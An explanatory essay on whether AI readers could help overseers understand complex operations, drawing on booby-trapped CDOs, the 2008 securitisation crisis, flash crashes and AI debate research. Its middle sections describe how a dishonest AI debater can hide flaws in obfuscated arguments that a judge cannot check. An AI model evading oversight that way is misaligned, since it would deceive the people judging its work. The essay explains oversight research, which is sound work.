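Honest sellers lose money too, because a buyer who can't rule out a trap has to assume there is one. In one illustration from the research, a tenth of the classes are lemons and the seller values a dollar of loans at 90 cents in cash. Mistrust costs him 6.2% of the value of a lemon-free portfolio if he sells the loans directly, and 1% if he can pool everything into one well-designed CDO. With many CDOs, it costs him 2.3% if buyers have unlimited computing power and 8.5% if they don't. Selling nothing would cost him 9%. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary on the research, observes that a trustworthy seller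 has no way to prove that the products are clean.

Nobody has shown that sellers did this before 2008. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, attributes the losses of that period to mistaken assumptions about whether loans would default independently, and treats traps as an additional danger.

### Why a faster computer doesn't settle it

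Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 is easy, but finding the two factors of 39,888,977 takes much longer, and the gap widens as the numbers get longer. Similarly, rigging a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) takes the seller little more work than packaging the loans honestly, while the buyer has to search for signs of rigging.

CITP describes a seller with 1,000 classes and 1,000 CDOs. If 50 of the classes are lemons, a buyer who checks every possible group of 50 must check about 10^85 groups. With 2,000 classes and 100 lemons, the number is about 10^171. A computer a million times faster would let the buyer handle only about 70 more classes in the same time. Faster methods exist, but the hardness assumption implies that their running time also eventually grows faster than any polynomial. The assumption also applies to an AI reader, because it is a program on a physical computer. The plain-language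 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* makes the same point about sophisticated traders with the best equipment.

The assumption could be false. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) studies a related problem and also conjectures that some planted patterns are detectable in principle but not in polynomial time. Its evidence is that low-degree tests, which roughly add up small patterns in the graph, fail to find them. This kind of evidence has predicted the limits of known algorithms for many problems. But *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes recent counterexamples in which low-degree tests fail and an efficient algorithm succeeds. None of them disproves the assumption about CDOs, but they are a reason not to treat it as settled. AI that is good at mathematics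 might find a better algorithm, which would help buyers more than faster hardware would.

Real cases may be too small for these limits to matter. Keith Irwin, commenting under CITP's post, pointed out that nobody had calculated how long the analysis would take for existing CDOs, and that a buyer might manage with an approximate answer. Boaz Barak, a co-author of the paper, agreed that they hadn't studied actual derivatives. He replied that their assumption concerns typical random cases, which are the ones that arise here, and so is stronger than the usual assumption about worst cases. The objection about size still seems right for many overseers. If three of the manufacturer's forty suppliers are coordinating their prices, an AI auditor could check all 9,880 possible groups of three. The mathematical results don't establish a particular size at which searching becomes hopeless.

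In other problems, computing power matters a great deal. Braverman and Pasricha (2014), in *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, study options on options, where each layer depends on the price of the one below. Pricing some of these to a precision of one part in a thousand takes on the order of 10^18 queries for three layers and 10^24 for four. Braverman and Pasricha suggest that a trader with more computing power could have a real advantage. But adding a layer takes only one more clause in the contract, and it multiplies the number of queries by about a million.

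### Limiting what the seller may build

Arora and colleagues discuss several remedies, most of which change the product rather than the buyer's computer. They propose payment formulas that a seller can't shift without tampering with many more loans, which would make the trap dense enough for known algorithms to find, but they leave the construction to a later paper. A contract could also fine the seller if anyone finds a trap, but an honest seller might unknowingly create a dense patch by accident. In some versions of the model, buyers can't find the trap even after the loans have defaulted, so a fine would rarely apply. A trusted authority could also supply the random numbers used to assign loans to pools, but real sellers have other constraints to meet when they build a pool, which makes this harder.

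Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, gives a more complete answer. The seller must use a particular published graph and chooses only which loan goes in which position. It is easy to confirm that the seller used this graph. Finding dense patches in an arbitrary graph may be intractable, but mathematicians know how to construct graphs that have none. Zuckerman uses expander graphs, in which any small group of loans is spread over nearly as many products as possible. He proves, without any unproven hardness assumption, that the seller can change the products' total value only slightly, wherever the lemons are placed.

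The construction allows each loan to appear in only a few of the products, the proof covers just two kinds of loan, and Zuckerman leaves CDOs made of CDOs for future work. But unlike the original model, the construction allows loans to default together when the economy worsens. More generally, overseers can sometimes avoid a hard analysis by requiring the operation to take a form that is easy to analyse. If a cardboard supplier knows which of its batches are weak, the director could specify in advance how batches are allocated to plants, rather than having to look for a pattern afterwards.

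### Proofs and debates

Many answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, and if an informant names the products and classes in a trap, a buyer can quickly confirm it by counting the lines between them. The informant's list is a short proof that the trap exists, but nobody knows of a short proof that a portfolio has no traps, and there may not be one.

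Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, extends checking to questions without a short proof. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the 2018 proposal's main theorem as showing that, with optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can get correct answers to any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

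A simple version shows where the judge's advantage comes from. Suppose one AI claims that a million recorded calculations lead to a certain total, and another says the total is wrong. The first must state the running total at the halfway point. The second then says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single calculation, which the judge checks herself. A billion calculations would take 30 rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that the number of bits a judge must read from the transcript grows at most with the logarithm of the size of the circuit that computes the answer.

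If overseeing an AI-run operation were like this, the optimists would be right about volume, because doubling the number of steps would add only one round of debate. Debate could also help people understand the operation, because the claim in dispute can be an explanation. For example, the director might ask whether the price of cardboard would have risen under the old stock target. If she can rerun the agent, the answer can be calculated, and two AI systems can argue over the steps of the calculation.

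Most questions about an operation are less clearly defined. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the formal results define correctness by a human's judgments and need only a few of them. This works poorly when people disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that splitting up a vague research question can leave smaller questions on which experts still differ, such as how much one experiment matters. The same would happen with a question like whether a supplier negotiated fairly. Splitting still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but how often they are is an open question, according to the paper.

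A debate that reaches the correct verdict may also do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters who follow the rules can disclose information they shouldn't through the transcript. If suppliers read the transcript of a debate about whether the purchasing agent overpaid, they could learn the most it was willing to pay. In experiments, debate has done better than the alternatives, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites results in which every method's success fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

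### Arguments that nobody can check

The original theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. When their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces that are too hard for anyone. The honest debater may know that the argument contains a flaw but be unable to locate it, so the judge has no reason to reject the argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments with people. It is another form of Arora and colleagues' booby trap, since one side knows or suspects that something is wrong but can't find it.

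An earlier fix, doubly-efficient debate, makes the first debater write out the full argument so that an honest debater needs only modest computing power. This makes the argument long. For a large change to a program, the debater would have to document how and why every part of the code works, and debate was attractive mainly as a way to avoid that.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose different roles for the two sides. A prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and an estimator only gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If the prover has hidden it so well that neither side can locate it, the estimator can give every subclaim a low probability,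 and the prover can't show that any one of them is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this procedure, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than the prover does. An honest prover also wins, but only if it can find a stable way to break up the claim. Stability means, roughly, that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on whether the main claim is true. A conclusion that needs all of a hundred independent subclaims to be true is unstable. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. An argument from a hundred overlapping tests, most of which have to pass, is much more stable. They think it reasonable to distrust unstable arguments when the underlying human judgments are imprecise. An earlier preprint had an error in its definition of stability that affected the main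 theorem, which the current version corrects.

When no stable argument exists, the procedure rejects the claim even if it is true. That is a sensible default for training an AI, but it can be a problem for an overseer, because explanations of why something happened in a business often have many links, and a correct one could be rejected for that reason. The main results also cover only questions where both "yes" and "no" have proofs that someone can check efficiently. As far as anyone knows, there is no such proof that a portfolio has no trap, so debate doesn't help an honest seller of CDOs convince a cautious buyer.

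### When being hard to understand pays

Economists have studied when sellers want to hide things, which the mathematics shows they can do. *Strategic Price Complexity in Retail Financial Markets* (Carlin, 2009) models firms that sell the same financial product and choose both a price and how complicated to make it. Complexity keeps some customers from learning which firm is cheapest, and those customers overpay. In the model, more competitors tend to produce more complexity. With many rivals, a firm is less likely to have the lowest price and win the informed customers, so it depends more on the uninformed ones.

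AI readers would remove sellers' incentive to complicate prices in Carlin's model if they kept every customer informed however complicated the prices were, but the incentive remains if some readers still can't understand the more complex prices. The result is theoretical, so how far sellers would go is an empirical question.

*Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) describes a similar case among shops selling computer memory through Pricewatch, a website that ranked offers by price. Easy comparison made customers for the cheapest memory extremely sensitive to price. The site at first ignored delivery charges, so some shops listed a module at $1 and then charged $40 for shipping. Pricewatch then required shops to offer a shipping option for memory at $11 or less and displayed the charge. Shops had other methods, such as advertising a poor-quality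 module at a very low price and then persuading visitors to the shop's own site to buy a better one.

Search still helped customers, since the cheapest modules sold at very thin margins and the shipping trick became harder to use. But each improvement affected only what the site compared, and shops could still make money on the rest. An AI reader could compare far more than a price ranking did, including return policies and component quality. How much sellers could still hide would depend on what they can vary that the reader can't see or doesn't weigh correctly.

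*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) found that US companies whose reports attract more automated downloads make those reports easier for software to process and avoid words that software is likely to count as negative. They avoided such words particularly after 2011, when researchers published a dictionary of negative financial words that showed companies which ones to avoid. The filings became easier for machines to read but, at least in tone, less informative. A measure of machine readability would not have detected that loss of information.

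The dictionary was easy to write around because everyone could see it. Keeping an AI reader's criteria private makes this harder, but a supplier who can buy the same reader as the director can test different wordings until one gets past it. The director would be safer with several readers, or with one that she changes without notice.

Whether better analysis makes obscurity unprofitable also depends on the penalty for being caught. Suppose a supplier can hide a $1,000 overcharge in a contract, and writing the confusing terms costs $200. If the director finds it, the supplier loses the overcharge and $4,000 of future business. Hiding it pays only if the chance of discovery is below 16%. If AI reduces the cost of writing the terms to zero, that threshold rises only to 20%, so a moderately good reader is still enough to make hiding unprofitable. Now suppose the supplier loses only the overcharge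 when caught. Hiding it then pays if the chance of discovery is below 80%, or below 100% if writing the terms costs nothing. In that case, a better reader mostly gives the supplier a reason to try more often.

The director can also refuse terms that her reader can't explain. Suppliers then gain nothing by confusing her, but she also turns away honest suppliers whose terms are complicated for good reasons, much as mistrust hurts honest sellers in Arora and colleagues' model. For cardboard, she would probably lose little by demanding a single delivered price per box. Suppliers could no longer hide anything in surcharges. They might ship thinner cardboard instead, but a plant can measure the thickness.

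## Securitised credit before 2008

Investors before 2008 could also have refused products they couldn't explain, but many bought them anyway. Researchers have since re-examined the documents, the loan records and the losses, so we can ask what a much faster reader would have found.

The basic product was the residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS). A bank pooled about 5,000 mortgages and sold bonds paid from the borrowers' repayments. It split the bonds into tranches, which took losses in a fixed order. If the junior tranches made up $20 million of a $100 million pool, they absorbed the first $20 million of losses before the senior tranche lost anything. Rating agencies gave senior tranches their top grade, AAA, and riskier ones lower grades such as BBB.

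Banks then pooled the riskier tranches into CDOs. Each CDO held tranches of about 150 RMBS and issued its own bonds, again with a fixed order of losses. *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) reproduces an example in which the CDO holds bonds rated BBB, and 76% of what it issues is rated AAA. A CDO-squared repeated the process with tranches of about 125 CDOs.

### A billion pages

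Seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated in *Rethinking the financial network* how much a diligent investor would have had to read to understand a securitised investment fully. He put the prospectus for a residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) at 200 pages, and the prospectus for a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) or CDO-squared at 300. The investor also had to read the prospectus of everything inside the investment. For a CDO containing 150 RMBS, the total was 300 + 150 × 200 = 30,300 pages. For a CDO-squared, Haldane gave a total of 1,125,000,300 pages.

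The last figure appears to be a mistake. Haldane multiplied the 300 pages of each CDO prospectus by the 200 pages of each RMBS prospectus, as if the investor had to reread all the RMBS prospectuses for every page of the CDO prospectus. Adding the page counts, as he did for a single CDO, gives 300 + 125 × 30,300 = 3,787,800 pages, about 1/300 of his figure.

The table compares an AI reader with a person who reads a page every two minutes for 2,000 hours a year. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. The last column is calculated at an assumed 500 tokens a page and $2 per million tokens read, and excludes the cost of what the AI writes.

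| Product | Pages | One person | AI reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMBS | 200 | 7 hours | $0.20 |
| CDO | 30,300 | 6 months | $30 |
| CDO-squared, corrected | 3.8 million | 63 years | $3,800 |
| CDO-squared, Haldane's figure | 1.1 billion | 18,750 years | $1.1 million |

Even the corrected figure is probably much too high, because it assumes that no two CDOs hold the same bonds. Haldane made that assumption when he calculated that up to 94 million mortgages could stand behind one CDO-squared. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) reports $5.8 trillion of mortgages in all the privately issued pools from 1998 to 2007, which would be only 29 million mortgages at $200,000 each. The paper also shows that the same BBB bonds appeared in one CDO after another. Derivatives that copied the bonds' performance helped turn $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds into $140 billion of CDO collateral.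 (Subprime loans went mostly to borrowers with poor credit histories.) Because the same bonds recurred, an AI reader would have to read each prospectus only once.

CDO-squareds were also rare. Cordell and colleagues found 48, worth $31 billion, while the CDOs they studied totalled $641 billion. Most of the losses therefore came from products that, by Haldane's count, required about 30,000 pages of reading. A small team could have read that much in a month or two.

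### Who would have paid for the analysis

A small team still costs money, and the safest tranches earned very little. Hardie and MacKenzie, who interviewed 90 people in these markets, argue that the returns could never have paid for adequate analysis. Each repackaging of mortgages gives analysts more to analyse but creates no more income to pay them, because the mortgage contracts fix what borrowers owe. They call this the lemon-squeezing problem.

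Hardie and MacKenzie report small returns. The Dublin unit that brought down the German bank Landesbank Sachsen made 0.53% on its investments in 2005, and Deutsche Bank earned about 0.10% on its commitments to support similar investments. At 0.10%, an investor with $10 million in a CDO-squared would earn $10,000 a year, enough to pay an experienced analyst for a few weeks at most, and the investor often had to decide in less time than that. The managers who chose a CDO's assets for investors also earned little. Hardie and MacKenzie quote a description of the typical manager as "two guys and a Bloomberg terminal in New Jersey".

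Reading with AI would cost $3,800 of that $10,000, and less if several investors split the cost. The argument about returns was strong in 2006, but it depends on the cost of skilled labour and would be much weaker today. But cheaper reading could lead banks to add layers. Each layer multiplied the number of pages by roughly 125 to 150 if the bonds inside didn't overlap, so between one and two more layers would cancel out a thousandfold fall in the cost of reading.

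Investors already had some automated help from a program called Intex, which held the payment rules of each deal. A buyer could enter assumptions about defaults and see which tranches would lose money. Hardie and MacKenzie say that few people used it, because proper use took more skilled work and computing than the returns on the bonds could justify, but Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) say in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that most investors used it. Both accounts could be partly right if many firms had the program but few ran more than a handful of scenarios. Cordell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia report that pricing the CDOs was among the easier parts of their study, which shows that the analysis was feasible for specialists working after the event, with no offer about to close.

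### What investors already knew

Foote and colleagues argue that investors had the facts but were wrong about house prices. They reject the popular account in which bankers deceived ignorant investors. Prospectuses gave detailed breakdowns of borrowers' credit scores and down payments. After a deal was sold, investors could track every loan in it month by month, including its balance and whether the borrower had fallen behind.

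Some information was missing, but lenders used a four-letter code to show investors whether they had verified a borrower's income and assets, taken the borrower's word for them, or not asked. Neither a person nor an AI could recover an income that nobody had recorded. An AI could have used the codes to count the loans with no recorded income, but investors could do that too, and they kept buying those loans.

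The best evidence that investors understood the risk is a report that Lehman's analysts published in August 2005. They forecast losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five scenarios for house prices. In the three most favourable, which had a combined probability of 80%, losses were between 1% and 6%. In the "pessimistic" scenario, with a 15% probability, prices stopped rising and losses reached 11.1%. In the "meltdown" scenario, with a 5% probability, prices fell by 5% a year and losses reached 17.1%. Prices actually fell faster than that, and by 2012 forecast losses on loans of the same age were about 22%. The analysts had estimated roughly correctly how losses depended on house prices, but their forecast of house prices was badly wrong.

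An AI that read every prospectus in 2005 would probably have produced much the same table. It would still have needed a forecast of house prices, and the specialists' forecasts would have misled it. JPMorgan's analysts still expected a quick recovery well into 2007.

John Paulson, the investor who made the most from the crash, had never traded mortgages before. His firm noticed that US house prices had risen by 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000, and by more than 7% a year in the next five years. The resulting bet made $15 billion, and its central idea required only those two figures and almost no reading. Michael Burry, who made nearly $1 billion with a similar bet, read dozens of prospectuses and searched hundreds more to find the worst mortgage pools to bet against. His reading helped him act on a view about housing that most people didn't share.

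The reports that Foote and colleagues cite from Lehman, JPMorgan and UBS show that somebody had done the analysis, but these banks all sold mortgage products, so the reports don't show that buyers had understood it. The losses are better evidence against deliberate deception. Of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, six owned companies that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into the bank's failing mortgage funds. Sellers who had hidden bad loans in particular products, as in Arora and colleagues' model, would presumably have kept less of the risk themselves.

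### Two floors of the same bank

Foote and colleagues report that, among AAA bonds issued in 2006, investors lost money on fewer than 10% of those made directly from mortgages and about 90% of those made from CDOs. The difference came from how analysts treated defaults that happen together.

Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB bonds, and each has a 5% chance of becoming worthless. The AAA tranche loses money only if more than 25 of them fail. If the failures are independent, five bonds fail on average, and the chance of more than 25 failing is below one in 100 billion. If all the bonds fail together whenever house prices fall, each still has a 5% chance of failing, but the AAA tranche now has a 5% chance of losing everything.

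Mortgage analysts at the banks modelled individual loans, so they could work out how a national fall in house prices would affect all of them at once. CDO analysts worked separately and instead estimated correlations from past market data, including the price of insurance against default on BBB bonds. The data contained no national fall in house prices, so the correlations came out low. At UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB subprime bonds, while the bank issued and held CDOs made of them.

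Combining the two kinds of analysis would have taken only simple arithmetic. According to Cordell and colleagues, losses of just 8% on a typical subprime pool would wipe out its BBB bonds. Losses exceeded 8% in both of the bad scenarios in Lehman's report, and the analysts gave those scenarios a combined probability of 20%. On these averages, even with Lehman's optimism about housing, a CDO made entirely of BBB subprime bonds had about a one in five chance of becoming worthless, including its AAA tranche.

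AI-assisted comprehension would probably have helped most here. The two sets of reports existed, sometimes in the same building, and an AI asked to compare them might well have found the contradiction in an afternoon. But an AI that estimated correlations from the CDO analysts' own data would have repeated their mistake. To find the contradiction, it would have needed access to both sets of reports and someone to ask for the comparison.

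### Links that nobody had recorded

More reading would have helped less in the panic of 2008, because much of the relevant information wasn't in any document that a single investor or supervisor could obtain. When Lehman failed, people believed it was a party to around $5 trillion of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. After offsetting claims cancelled out, the payouts came to about $5 billion. For a time, outsiders couldn't tell which figure was closer to the truth, and banks stopped lending to each other.

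Haldane attributed this partly to the way supervisors collected data. They examined banks one by one and knew little about the links between them, which he compared to judging an electricity grid from data on its power stations without the power lines. They also knew little about the vehicles that banks kept off their balance sheets. If bank A buys insurance from bank B, A's safety depends on B's other trading partners and on their partners too, and A can't learn about any of them from its contract with B.

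Haldane's colleagues simulated how much this uncertainty could widen the range of possible prices for default insurance. They assumed that each of the insurer's trading partners had a 10% chance of default. Adding partners narrowed the range only when A knew fairly well how they were linked. In that case, increasing the number of partners from two to fifty shrank the range from 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 2. When A knew little about the links, the same increase widened the range from 27 basis points to 87.

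Foote and colleagues agree on this point, although they reject deception as the cause of the boom. They write that in the worst phase of the crisis, everyone knew banks faced hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, but not which banks would bear them. The authorities did not set out to collect much of the missing data until afterwards.

The missing information could also be a single name. Goldman Sachs's offer documents for a CDO called Abacus listed every security in it, and an investor could have traced each one to its individual loans. US regulators later accused the bank of failing to disclose properly that Paulson, who was betting against the deal, had helped choose the securities. Even a perfect summary of the documents would not have included that fact.

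Even the basic facts took years to establish. A credible estimate from January 2008 put the losses on these CDOs at $500 billion, out of a trillion dollars issued. Cordell and colleagues, in the May 2012 version of their paper, nearly five years after the first panic in August 2007, put them at $420 billion out of $641 billion. It took them a long time to decide which CDOs belonged to the market, because they could find no source that had defined it systematically. A database that an earlier researcher had used included 142 deals that they left out and missed 134 that they counted. AI could speed up that sorting a great deal if it had access to the commercial records they used.

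### Longer rules and simpler rules

Supervisors also had to apply longer and longer rules. The Basel Accords are international agreements on how much capital (owners' money that can absorb losses) banks must hold. The first, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and the third was more than 600. Haldane and Vasileios Madouros cited these page counts in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a Bank of England paper for a meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving equations of motion, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that supervisors in a complex financial system would likewise do better with simple rules. "You do not fight complexity with complexity," Haldane said, as quoted in NBR's *Regulators are fighting fires with fire* (2012).

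In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* of the paper, a participant named McAndrews asked whether modern data analysis had made it much cheaper for supervisors to handle 7,500 pieces of information about a bank instead of 75. AI has strengthened this objection considerably. Haldane's reply was more about estimation than workload. He thought that the whole method of calculating risks precisely and setting capital to match might be flawed, and that the banks had made the same error themselves. An overseer who reads 7,500 numbers quickly can still calibrate them to past data that is a poor guide to the future. Haldane admitted that he didn't know what the simpler rules should look like, so his proposal is hard to test.

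Five years later, the Bank of England economists Noss and Murphy defended complex rules in *The Dog and the Boomerang*. They argued that some risks curve more like a boomerang than a frisbee, so simple rules can misjudge them. In their case, which concerns derivatives whose values depend on interest rates, a bank might gain £10 million if the two-year rate rises by one percentage point and lose £9 million if the three-year rate does. One simple rule nets these to a risk of £1 million, which is right only if the two rates move together. If the two-year rate falls by a point while the three-year rate rises by one, the bank loses £19 million. Another simple rule ignores the offset and always assumes a loss of £19 million, which makes a well-hedged bank look very risky.

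Regulators used something like the second rule in 2012, setting capital requirements at a fixed percentage of total face value. Hedged portfolios that had never lost much needed so much capital under this rule that it risked driving banks away from central clearing, where one institution stands between all buyers and sellers. The replacement groups exposures into three maturity ranges and allows some offsetting between them.

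Noss and Murphy show convincingly that simple rules can be both too strict and too lax, but their solution needs past data that include the right kind of stress. It is reasonable to expect such data for interest rates, but the CDO analysts didn't have them for house prices. Complex rules are therefore safest for risks that have already led to several kinds of failure, and AI that processes the same records faster doesn't change that.

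Page counts are also a poor guide to how hard a rule is to understand. Colliard and Georg (2020), in *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, note that the third Basel Accord covers many more subjects than the first. They treat a regulation as an algorithm that takes in a bank's accounts and returns a decision, and they count its operations and the quantities it uses. Some parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the crisis, are about equally long but differ greatly in complexity by these measures. A shorter rule can be harder because it relies on more abstract concepts. For example, a bank would need a large model to apply the one-line rule "Hold enough capital to survive a once-in-a-century loss".

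Colliard and Georg distinguish three kinds of complexity. A rule can cover many different things, be hard for a person to understand, or take a lot of work to apply. AI can explain difficult text and do long calculations, so it should help with the second and third. It helps less with the first, because someone still has to decide whether each requirement makes sense. Their criticism also applies to Haldane's billion pages. Two RMBS prospectuses with largely similar terms take 400 pages, but the second takes much less work to understand than the first.

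### What supervisors missed, and what they left alone

In April 2007, Sheila Bair, who chaired the US agency that insures bank deposits, told Congress that many subprime borrowers could avoid foreclosure if lenders offered them traditional loans such as 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. On this view, borrowers were falling behind because their interest rates jumped after two years. Foote and colleagues checked the loan records and found that on one common type of subprime loan made in January 2005, the rate jumped from 7.5% to 11.4% after two years with no visible rise in missed payments. Among all borrowers who lost their homes from 2007 to 2010, 84% had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan. Only 12% had a higher one, so fixed rates would have prevented at most 12% of the foreclosures.

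Bair made a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Records that counted against it were already accumulating when she spoke, since the January 2005 loans had reset three months earlier. An AI with access to the monthly data could have tested her explanation within days. Ruling it out would have been useful even if the AI did not find the right explanation.

Supervisors had less excuse for missing the dangers of lending without proof of income and of selling the loans on. The housing journalist Lew Sichelman warned about both in 1990, and in 2005 the *Wall Street Journal* discussed the incentives of lenders who sold their riskier loans. Public warnings don't prove that supervisors understood the danger, but better reading tools would have added little to what they could learn from a newspaper. At Jackson Hole, the economist Adam Posen said that top central bankers and supervisors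 had decided to allow very lax regulation for 15 years. The Kansas City Fed record gives this as his opinion, without evidence about what particular officials knew. To the extent that he is right, the failure was a policy choice that AI-assisted comprehension wouldn't have prevented.

One US rule falls somewhere between the two kinds of failure. *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2023) describes how the Recourse Rule reduced the capital that large banks needed if they held the highest-rated CDO tranches. Regulators knew they were treating these tranches as safer than others, since that was the rule's purpose, but they didn't have to know why the tranches were safe. A bank or its supervisor could look up the rating, which depended on the rating agencies' assumption that BBB bonds would rarely default together.

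## Electronic markets and their supervisors since 2008

Someone buying a CDO usually had at least a few days to read about it. But on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 9% below the previous day's close, and most of the fall and recovery happened within half an hour. Most of the trading was done by computer programs, which were much simpler than today's agents but bought and sold without a person approving each order. Markets therefore have the longest public record of anything like AI-run operations. Supervisors later acquired better computers, and the record gives some idea of whether they then explained events faster.

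### Two crashes and their explanations

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which covers shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which covers futures, investigated the 2010 crash together. Their staff published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* on 30 September, 147 days after the event. They traced the crash to a mutual fund company that had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against falling share prices. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

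Volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If they then traded those contracts among themselves five times, volume would reach 50,000 and the target would rise to 4,500, even with no new buyers. The staff found a similar pattern in one 14-second stretch, when high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

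The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems stopped trading because the prices looked wrong. This left few real offers, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

People disputed this account almost at once. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, replied that the fund company's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while its program was selling. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the program mostly waited for buyers and so did little to push the price down. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, found that high-frequency traders hadn't changed their trading pattern when prices fell.

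In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, or placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. The CFTC also alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash, though the staff's 2010 account hadn't mentioned him. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) analysed the exchange's order messages in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* and thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash.

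The exchange's records had contained Sarao's orders all along, and an AI searching for large orders that someone kept moving and cancelling would probably have found them within days. Experts with excellent data still disagree about whether the crash would have happened without him. That question is much harder because other traders would have behaved differently too, and nobody can rerun the afternoon to see how.

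The second event was in the market for US government bonds, called Treasuries. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year bond fell by about 16 basis points and rose back again between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., with no obvious news. Five US authorities published a joint staff report 271 days later. They described weak retail sales figures earlier that morning, traders with similar positions to unwind, and a fall in the number of bonds on offer near the current price, but they found no single cause.

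Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017) later proposed an explanation for the crash in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*. They counted tiny crashes in individual shares during the three minutes after the stock market opened at 9:30, and found 2.6 times as many as in any other three-minute window in the previous ten weekdays. The timing suggests a link between the two markets, but something else could have disturbed both.

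Two later events belong in the same comparison.

| Event | How long it lasted | Wait for an official account | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares and futures, May 2010 | About half an hour | 147 days | A large automated sale set off the fall |
| US Treasuries, October 2014 | 12 minutes | 271 days | No single cause |
| Sterling against the dollar, October 2016 | Minutes | 98 days | No single cause |
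| GameStop shares, January 2021 | Several weeks | Almost nine months | Enthusiastic buyers mattered more than trapped short sellers |

These four events show no sign that explanations came faster as computers improved. But four events of different kinds can't establish a trend, and the delays before publication include time that several agencies needed to agree on a text. Two of the four accounts gave no cause and would count as open cases under a strict measure.

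### An audit trail for every order

Much of the work in 2010 was collecting records from many exchanges and brokers and putting them in sequence. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that tracks every order for US shares and listed options from the time a broker receives it until it is traded or cancelled. If a broker splits an order into 300 pieces and sends them to twelve exchanges, an investigator can trace all 300 to the original order and the account behind it.

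Brokers began reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2020, ten years after the flash crash that prompted it. The start was delayed because the exchanges had to replace their first contractor. The SEC had expected about 58 billion records a day, and busy days now bring several hundred billion. Bidders had offered to run the central system for roughly $36 million to $55 million a year, but by 2025 it cost around $250 million a year. Brokers have further costs, and in 2016 the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost the whole industry $1.7 billion a year.

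SEC staff have already used CAT data to examine the surge in GameStop's share price. They found that purchases by short sellers, who had bet on a fall and were buying back shares, were a small part of all buying. Many people had believed that these purchases caused the surge. The data also showed that the number of accounts trading the share rose from about 10,000 at the start of January to nearly 900,000 on one day late in the month. The SEC could not easily have obtained that count from any earlier system.

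But CAT covers neither futures nor Treasuries, so it would have missed the markets in which the 2010 and 2014 events began. It also can't always show who acted first, because brokers' clocks are allowed to be up to 50 milliseconds off the official time, while a trading program can react in less than one. If two brokers' records are 20 milliseconds apart, even an AI that reads both instantly can't determine which order came first. Regulators receive the corrected and linked records only on the fifth day after a trade, which is early enough for an investigation but too late to help during a crash.

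The SEC has since been cutting CAT back. In February 2025 it excused brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers, after years of complaints about privacy. An investigator who needs a name now has to ask the broker. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's method of dividing CAT's costs between exchanges and brokers. CAT was still running at the end of that year, but the SEC had relaxed some requirements to save money and promised a wider review.

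### Derivatives data that nobody could use

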